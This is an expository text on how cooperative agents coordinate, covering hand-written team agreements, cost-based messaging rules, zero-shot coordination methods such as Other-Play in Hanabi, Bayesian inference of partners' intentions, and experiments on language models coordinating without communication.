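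Central training was still the standard way to train cooperative agents in simulators in 2025. Designers of language-model teams have more often trained one model and then run several copies with written instructions, as in Yadav and colleagues' experiment. Training copies to work together has proved difficult. In a September 2026 interview cited by Imas and colleagues, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that such training easily gets stuck with the agents working independently instead of dividing the work. This may be another case of person-by-person optimality, because an agent that does only its share of a job gains nothing unless the others do theirs. Brown attributed less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

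Agents trained together may also do badly with new partners. Even with familiar partners, the designer usually can't tell how far the trained policies are from optimal.

### Agreements in the locker room

Designers can also write part of the coordination themselves. In *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork*, Stone and Veloso (1999) did this for eleven simulated footballers. The players could plan freely before the game and at half-time. During play, the 22 players on both sides shared one unreliable channel, and each could hear at most one message every fifth of a second.

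Stone and Veloso call the plans that every player memorises beforehand a "locker-room agreement". Their soccer team's agreement specified several formations, the roles in each, and set-plays for recurring situations such as corner kicks. The team normally used four defenders, four midfielders and two forwards. If it was losing by at least as many goals as there were minutes left, it switched to three defenders, three midfielders and four forwards. If it was winning by that much, it switched to eight defenders, two midfielders and no forwards.

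Every player could see the clock and the score, so they could all change formation at the same moment without sending a message. This arrangement is much like the imaginary coordinator, except that Stone and Veloso wrote the coordinator's rules by hand. They chose the formations after playing each one against the others for 24 games, and did not try to calculate the best possible rules.

A role gave each player some freedom, such as a range of positions to choose from. Stone and Veloso played a team with flexible positions and set-plays against an otherwise identical team with fixed positions and no set-plays. The team with both features won 34 of 38 games, drew three and lost one. A team with only flexible positions won 26, and one with only set-plays won 28. The extra structure helped against that opponent, but the results don't show how much better a team could have played.

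The agreement also helped more replies get through the channel. If one player asked all ten teammates where they were and they answered at once, only one reply got through. When they replied in turn, based on their shirt numbers, an average of 8.1 replies got through. A player never stopped to wait for an answer. If two players believed the team was in different formations, they adopted the more recent one.

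### When is a message worth sending?

Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, trusted advance plans less. He had built teams of simulated helicopter pilots for military exercises, and their carefully planned coordination kept failing in unexpected ways. Once, a scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. Another time, the commander flew home and left the others at the battle position. Tambe could add a rule for each failure only after it had happened.

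His alternative was STEAM, a set of general rules for teamwork. The agents must commit to a team plan together before starting it. An agent that learns the plan has succeeded, become impossible or lost its purpose must make sure its teammates know before it stops. If a scout crashes, the others can see that the plan depended on the scout and look for a replacement.

Announcing every change would overload the channel, so STEAM compares costs. Let B be the benefit to the team if everyone stops a plan together, τ the probability that the teammates don't already know it is over, M the penalty if they then act out of step, and C the cost of a message. Sending the message gives an expected utility of B − C, and staying silent gives B − τM. The agent should therefore send it when

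τM > C.

For example, suppose a message lowers the team's utility by 2 and there is a 10% chance that the teammates haven't noticed something. The agent should report an enemy tank if missing it would lower utility by 50, but not a passed landmark if missing it would lower utility by 5. When the agent isn't sure that the plan is over, STEAM also accounts for the utility lost by interrupting the team needlessly. In practice, Tambe gave the agents only rough values such as low, medium and high.

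He compared three teams of four pilots under six sets of conditions, including poor visibility and a greater disadvantage to sending messages. The team that followed the rule completed its mission every time. A team that always communicated did too, but it sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, and with more than six pilots this team could no longer run in real time on the same computer. A team that sent messages only when the penalty was high never completed the mission. In another exercise, a similar team succeeded with one or two messages, but failed when some helicopters arrived late.

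STEAM's rule resembles the net value of an information structure, applied to one message at a time, but it leaves out some of what team-optimal rules would use. For example, if a pilot always reports tanks, teammates who hear nothing can infer that the pilot probably hasn't seen any. The value of one report also depends on who else will send one, as in the shipyard. STEAM partly accounts for this by assuming that teammates in the same place can see the same things.

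Stone and Veloso replied to Tambe that plans made in advance can still be flexible. Both approaches had some success in their own settings. Football has a limited set of recurring situations and a half-time break when teams can revise the agreement, whereas Tambe's pilots kept meeting situations that nobody had planned for. Tambe reused all 283 of STEAM's rules without changes for a second group of helicopters, but only 110 of them for a football team.

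### Sensors that may disagree

Hager and Durrant-Whyte (2013) had already turned to such shortcuts in a robotics project in the 1980s. In *Information and Multi-Sensor Coordination*, they treated a robot's sensors as a team with a manager that combines their readings. They took the information structure and the decision rules from Marschak and Radner, but noted that optimal solutions are "often difficult or impossible to find".

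They also gave each sensor its own utility, which is highest when the team's estimate equals the sensor's reading. A sensor joins a consensus only if agreeing increases its utility. Two sensors with the same standard deviation σ agree if their readings are no more than 2σ apart, and the consensus is then the average. For example, two range-finders with a standard deviation of 10 cm would agree if their readings differed by 15 cm, but not if they differed by 50 cm.

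Hager and Durrant-Whyte wanted a faulty sensor to be able to disagree, and thought a team with one shared utility couldn't allow this. But such a team could include the chance of a fault in its prior and give less weight to a reading far from the others. Their test is much easier to compute, but it is strict. Two working sensors with independent, normally distributed errors will still disagree about 16% of the time.

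To study control as well as estimation, Hager and Durrant-Whyte simulated robots chasing other robots across a field with obstacles, and tried three ways of choosing directions. Robots that used only local information chased whatever they could see, and might miss chances to cooperate. When the manager chose a target and every robot had to follow it regardless of the danger, some pursuers were destroyed on the way. In the third version, the manager offered an incentive to chase a target, but a robot could ignore it to avoid an obstacle. Hager and Durrant-Whyte found this promising, but they reported no scores for the three methods and had no optimal solution for comparison. They also conceded that they could easily have developed these methods without team theory.

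## What if the agents were not designed together?

A locker-room agreement helps only the agents that made it. Delivery robots from two manufacturers may meet in a narrow corridor, and a company may set language models from two providers to work on the same program. Such agents can still share a utility function, such as one that rewards clearing the corridor or finishing the program. But nobody chose their rules jointly, so no agent knows its partner's rule. Often it also doesn't know what the partner can see or do, and has to work this out while acting.

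Researchers study two versions of this problem. In the first, ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins partners it has never met, such as a robot joining an existing football team. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines it as designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the idea to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken. The newcomer can watch its teammates and adapt, but those teammates may follow any rules at all.

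Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied a version of this problem in which independently trained agents meet for the first time and must coordinate well immediately. Their designers may agree in advance on a general training method, but not on anything specific to the task. Each agent can therefore assume that its partner was also designed to work with unfamiliar agents.

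### Cross-play

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give a small example. Two agents each choose one of three actions, with these team payoffs:

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B | Agent 2 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 1 chooses C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

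Agents that train together can settle on A or on B and earn 2 either way. If an agent from a pair that settled on A meets one from a pair that settled on B, they earn −2. If both kinds of pair are equally common, agents from different pairs earn 0 on average, although they could have earned 1 for certain by choosing C.

Self-play is the score of agents with the partners they trained with. Cross-play is the score of agents from separate training runs. For two pairs of agents with rules α and α′, it is

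½ J(α₁, α′₂) + ½ J(α′₁, α₂),

where J is the expected team payoff. The average covers both ways of mixing the pairs because the two agents may have different roles.

Training by self-play rewards any convention that the partners share, however arbitrary, and a complex task offers many. If a convention had ten details, each equally likely to go either of two ways, two separate runs would agree on all ten only once in 1,024 times. Agents from the same run can therefore score very well together but very badly with agents from other runs, even if the runs used the same program and differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training.

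### Hanabi and Other-Play

Most research on zero-shot coordination uses the card game Hanabi. The cards have five colours and five ranks, and the players try to build one stack per colour in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of a limited number of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or rank. The players lose a life when someone plays a card out of order, and the game ends when they have lost three.

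Hints are scarce, so good players give them extra meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play the first card from the left. This works well if the partner knows the code. Hu and colleagues found one agent that hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

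Their remedy, Other-Play, uses the symmetries of the game, which are the ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. Swapping red and blue throughout Hanabi leaves the same game, and its five colours allow 120 relabellings. Ordinary self-play maximises J(α₁, α₂). Other-Play instead maximises

E[J(α₁, φ(α₂))],

where φ is a relabelling chosen at random and φ(α₂) is agent 2's rule after the relabelling. In practice, each agent sees its own random recolouring of the cards in every training game. A code based on blue then stops working, because what one agent sees as blue may look green to its partner. The agents have to find rules that work under every recolouring. In the table above, A and B are interchangeable, so Other-Play values either at 0 and C at 1.

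Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three seeds. Some agents also had to predict whether each of their own cards was safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

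Other-Play barely reduced self-play scores. It did not remove every arbitrary code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which Other-Play still allows because the code treats all colours alike.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two agents, averaging 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed, so a high score with such similar agents is weak evidence of how well an agent will play with people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers a more direct test, using artificial partners that imitate human players and are based on more than 100,000 human games.

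### Later results

Other-Play requires a list of the game's symmetries, and two Other-Play agents may still be incompatible. Many training programs give agents a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available actions. Forkel and colleagues found a method that enlarges this bonus and needs no list of symmetries. They proved that in an idealised form of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policies, which treat interchangeable actions alike.

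In the three-action example, an agent whose partner chooses almost at random expects about 1/3 from either A or B and 1 from C. Both agents therefore lean towards C. After training, the designer makes each agent always take its most probable action, so both choose C.

A standard training program with a much larger entropy bonus than usual achieved the best cross-play score yet in Hanabi. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) report in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that the best zero-shot methods score above 24 points, compared with just over 20 for experienced human players. Those 24-point scores come from pairs of agents trained by the same program, so they don't show that the agents would do better with people than people do.

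The method can also lead every run to the same bad policy. Suppose two agents each choose A, B or C. They score 10 if both choose A, −10 if only one does, and 3 if neither does. Choosing A requires no arbitrary convention. But with an almost random partner, the expected score is about −3.3 for A and about −1.3 for B or C, so the agents avoid A and score 3. Forkel and colleagues report very poor policies of this kind in Yokai, a newer test game.

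Two companies would also write different programs, even if they agreed on the training method. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, made 22 versions of an Other-Play program and kept the 11 whose agents played Yokai well with themselves. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 between agents from the same version and 4.85 between agents from different versions. The small program differences they tried apparently don't matter, at least for this method and game. But one team made all the versions, and separate companies might interpret the same method less consistently.

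Language models do worse at Hanabi. According to Hayler and colleagues, the strongest agents in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) average about 15 points, even when a program works out what each hint implies for them. The scoring was also generous, because agents kept their points after losing all their lives, whereas zero-shot research usually scores such games as zero.

### Inferring what a partner is doing

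An agent with time to watch its partner can try to work out the partner's intentions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed a method for this, called Bayesian Delegation, in *Too Many Cooks*. It assumes that the job consists of known sub-tasks, such as chopping a tomato or putting it on a plate. The agent keeps a probability for each possible assignment of agents to sub-tasks, including assignments where two agents work on the same one.

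After each step, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(allocation | actions so far) ∝ P(allocation) · P(actions so far | allocation).

To calculate the last factor, the agent plans each sub-task itself and assumes that its partner usually takes good actions for whatever sub-task it has. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to

e^(βQ(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the expected future reward for that sub-task after taking a. A partner with β = 0 would act at random, and one with a very large β would always take the best action. Wang and colleagues set β to 1.3.

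Suppose two cooks each stand between a tomato and a lettuce, and a step in the right direction is worth 2 more than a step in the wrong one. A cook who wants the tomato then steps towards it with probability e^2.6/(e^2.6 + 1), or 93%. At first, all four allocations of cooks to ingredients are equally likely. If cook 1 steps towards the lettuce and cook 2 towards the tomato, the probability that cook 1 has the lettuce and cook 2 the tomato rises from 25% to 87%. Each cook then acts on the most probable allocation. When updating these probabilities, each cook treats its own actions as an outside observer would, which helps the cooks reach the same conclusion.

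Wang and colleagues tested the method in small simulated kitchens, with three layouts and three recipes. The agents had up to 100 steps to chop the ingredients, put them on a plate and deliver the dish. They could see the whole kitchen but couldn't communicate. In one layout, a counter separated them, so they had to pass ingredients across it. The table gives the average number of steps, so lower is better.

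| Type of agent | Two of the same type | Three of the same type | Paired with each other type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 48.3 |
| Starts with all allocations equally likely | 50.4 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| Never updates its probabilities | 37.6 | 41.3 | 50.0 |
| Never shares a sub-task | 71.6 | 67.2 | 62–63 |
| Ignores what others are doing | 71.1 | 75.9 | 62–63 |

Two agents gained less from watching each other than from starting with sensible expectations. Bayesian Delegation initially favours allocations that the agents can finish quickly. Two agents needed 15 more steps without this starting point, but only 2 more when they did not update their expectations by watching each other. Updating mattered more with three agents, and with a salad recipe that the cooks could complete in several orders. If two cooks on opposite sides of the counter began with different orders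 in mind and never updated, they could recover only by luck.

The averages in the last column, which show almost no advantage for Bayesian Delegation with unfamiliar partners, are not directly comparable. Bayesian Delegation's average leaves out the best partner, another Bayesian Delegation agent, which the other types' averages include. It is fairer to compare agents paired with the same partner. An agent that starts with all allocations equally likely needs about 50 steps with a copy of itself, 37 with a Bayesian Delegation agent, and 38 with an agent that never updates. Most of the gain from 50 to 37 therefore also comes from the partner's starting expectations.

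The method needs a lot of computation in larger teams because each agent has to plan for all the others. With three sub-tasks, there are 9 allocations for two agents and 243 for five.

### Inferring what a partner can do

An agent needs to know what its partner can do as well as what the partner intends to do. But Bayesian Delegation gives every partner the same β and assumes that they can all carry out the sub-tasks in the same way.

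*Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (2024) describes two common ways to learn about an unknown teammate. An agent can compare the current situation with its past experience, or it can define several types of teammate and estimate the probability of each from the teammate's behavior. The types can differ in ability as well as intention.

In the shipyard example, an agent should also accept orders at 24 if its colleague's phone is broken. Suppose the agent starts with a 10% estimate that the phone is broken, and sees each evening whether the colleague accepted an order. A colleague with a working phone accepts one on half of all days. Accepting at 24 is worthwhile once the agent's estimate exceeds 68%.

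| Days without an acceptance | Chance that the phone is broken |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 5 | 78% |

The agent should therefore start accepting at 24 after five days. If the phone is broken, waiting loses the team 2 a day on average. If it works, there is still a 1 in 32 chance of five refusals in a row, but the agent would then discover its mistake at the first acceptance.

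Intentions and abilities are hard to separate because both affect the same actions. A cook who wanders away from the tomato may be bad at finding it, or may be fetching a plate. A designer could have the agent estimate β separately for each partner, but a low β would make every action weaker evidence of what that partner intends. What an agent learns about a partner's abilities stays useful for longer than what it learns about the partner's intentions. Once the cooks finish chopping the tomato, it no longer helps much to know who was chopping it, but a cook who was slow with a knife will probably be slow with the lettuce too.

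### Language models that cannot communicate

People can often coordinate without communicating or watching each other by choosing whatever stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 language models on questions that other researchers had given to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. A typical question offers "Friday lunchtime", "Monday morning", "Saturday night", "Sunday night" and "Wednesday evening". Participants had to pick an option, guess what a partner would choose, or coordinate with a partner who was trying to do the same.

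The score is the chance that two randomly chosen participants give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. Random choices score about 1, and full agreement on a question with five options scores 5. The table gives averages over 14 questions in each city. The Llama and Qwen columns each combine the answers of several large models from one family.

| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
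| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models match or beat people in nearly every row, but much of their agreement arises because related models tend to give the same answers whether or not they are trying to match anyone. On the Nottingham questions, people's score rose by 0.98 when they tried to coordinate instead of just picking an answer, while Llama's rose by 0.29 and Qwen's by 0.15. When Aharon and colleagues combined models from three families, people clearly did better than the mixed group on the Nottingham guessing and coordination questions.

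The models also differed from people in which options they treated as salient. Asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people tended to guess that a partner would choose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Longer reasoning didn't help GPT-oss-120B, which often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list.

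Mixing GPT-oss-120B's answers with people's lowered the coordination score by 0.54 in Amsterdam and by 0.87 in Nottingham, compared with people alone, leaving about 1.3 in Nottingham. If half of the mixed answers came from the model, matches between people would account for much of that 1.3, so a person and the model can hardly have matched more often than by chance.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the model because the standard instructions described its partner as another language model. When the instructions instead described both partners as people from the city in question, the loss shrank to 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham.

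### Better prediction or more predictable agents?

Designers can help agents work with strangers by making them better at predicting their partners or easier for their partners to predict. Hayler and colleagues compared language models on a game that shows what each approach can achieve. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn on a light for Bob at no cost, or pay 5 to remove the wall between them so he can see the animal. Either player can also end the game for a small payoff.

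If they have agreed on what the light means, they earn 10. Otherwise, Alice has to estimate the probability p that Bob will read the light as she does. If he guesses the wrong animal whenever he reads it differently, signalling earns 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, which is better than the 5 from removing the wall only if p is above 3/4.

Most of the models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean a cat. In one game, it took that risk while acknowledging that neither meaning was inherently preferable. Its partner, GPT-5.2, guessed a dog, citing the "natural convention". Pairs of different models scored well below 5 on average.

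Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of games to about 5%, although its copies didn't interpret the light consistently. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall under the original instructions. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often with more reasoning, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

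These failures are a reason to make agents more predictable. Hayler and colleagues added a short text to each agent's instructions, telling it to avoid arbitrary conventions and role assignments. The models then consistently removed the wall. The text reduced the failure rate on six of nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and on five for GPT-5.2. It helped less when models had to write a complete program in advance instead of choosing one action at a time. Other-Play relies on the same idea. In Hanabi, it made agents far more compatible and had almost no downside.

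Predictability can reduce the reward in other games, where a pair that always removes the wall gets half of what it could get by using a shared signal. It also requires designers to agree on the same principles. Hayler and colleagues tried a game in which one lever had a slightly higher reward than the others and a different lever had a big red arrow pointing at it. Either lever is a reasonable choice for an agent designed to be predictable, and the models often chose different ones.

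Better prediction doesn't require the partner's designer to cooperate, which matters when the partner is a person or an older machine. It can also yield a higher expected utility. If Alice knows that Bob is Gemini 3 Pro, she can use the light to mean a cat and expect 10. But prediction needs evidence, and a single short game may not provide any until it is too late to use.

Prediction can also fail when both agents adapt. If the agents in the earlier A/B table start with different actions and each switches to the other's last action, they will swap actions forever and never match. Hayler and colleagues describe a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each waiting for the other to go first. Yielding works well with human drivers because they usually go ahead, but neither car went ahead here.

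Agents have more reason to be predictable when they meet only once and the stakes are high. Over a longer partnership, they can learn each other's habits and settle on their own convention. Wang and colleagues suggest that two cooks might develop a convention that one always gives way, so that they no longer need to infer each other's intentions. A general rule against arbitrary conventions can hinder this. In the tasks where Hayler and colleagues' agents had time to establish a signal during play, the added text made them keep choosing the safe option instead.
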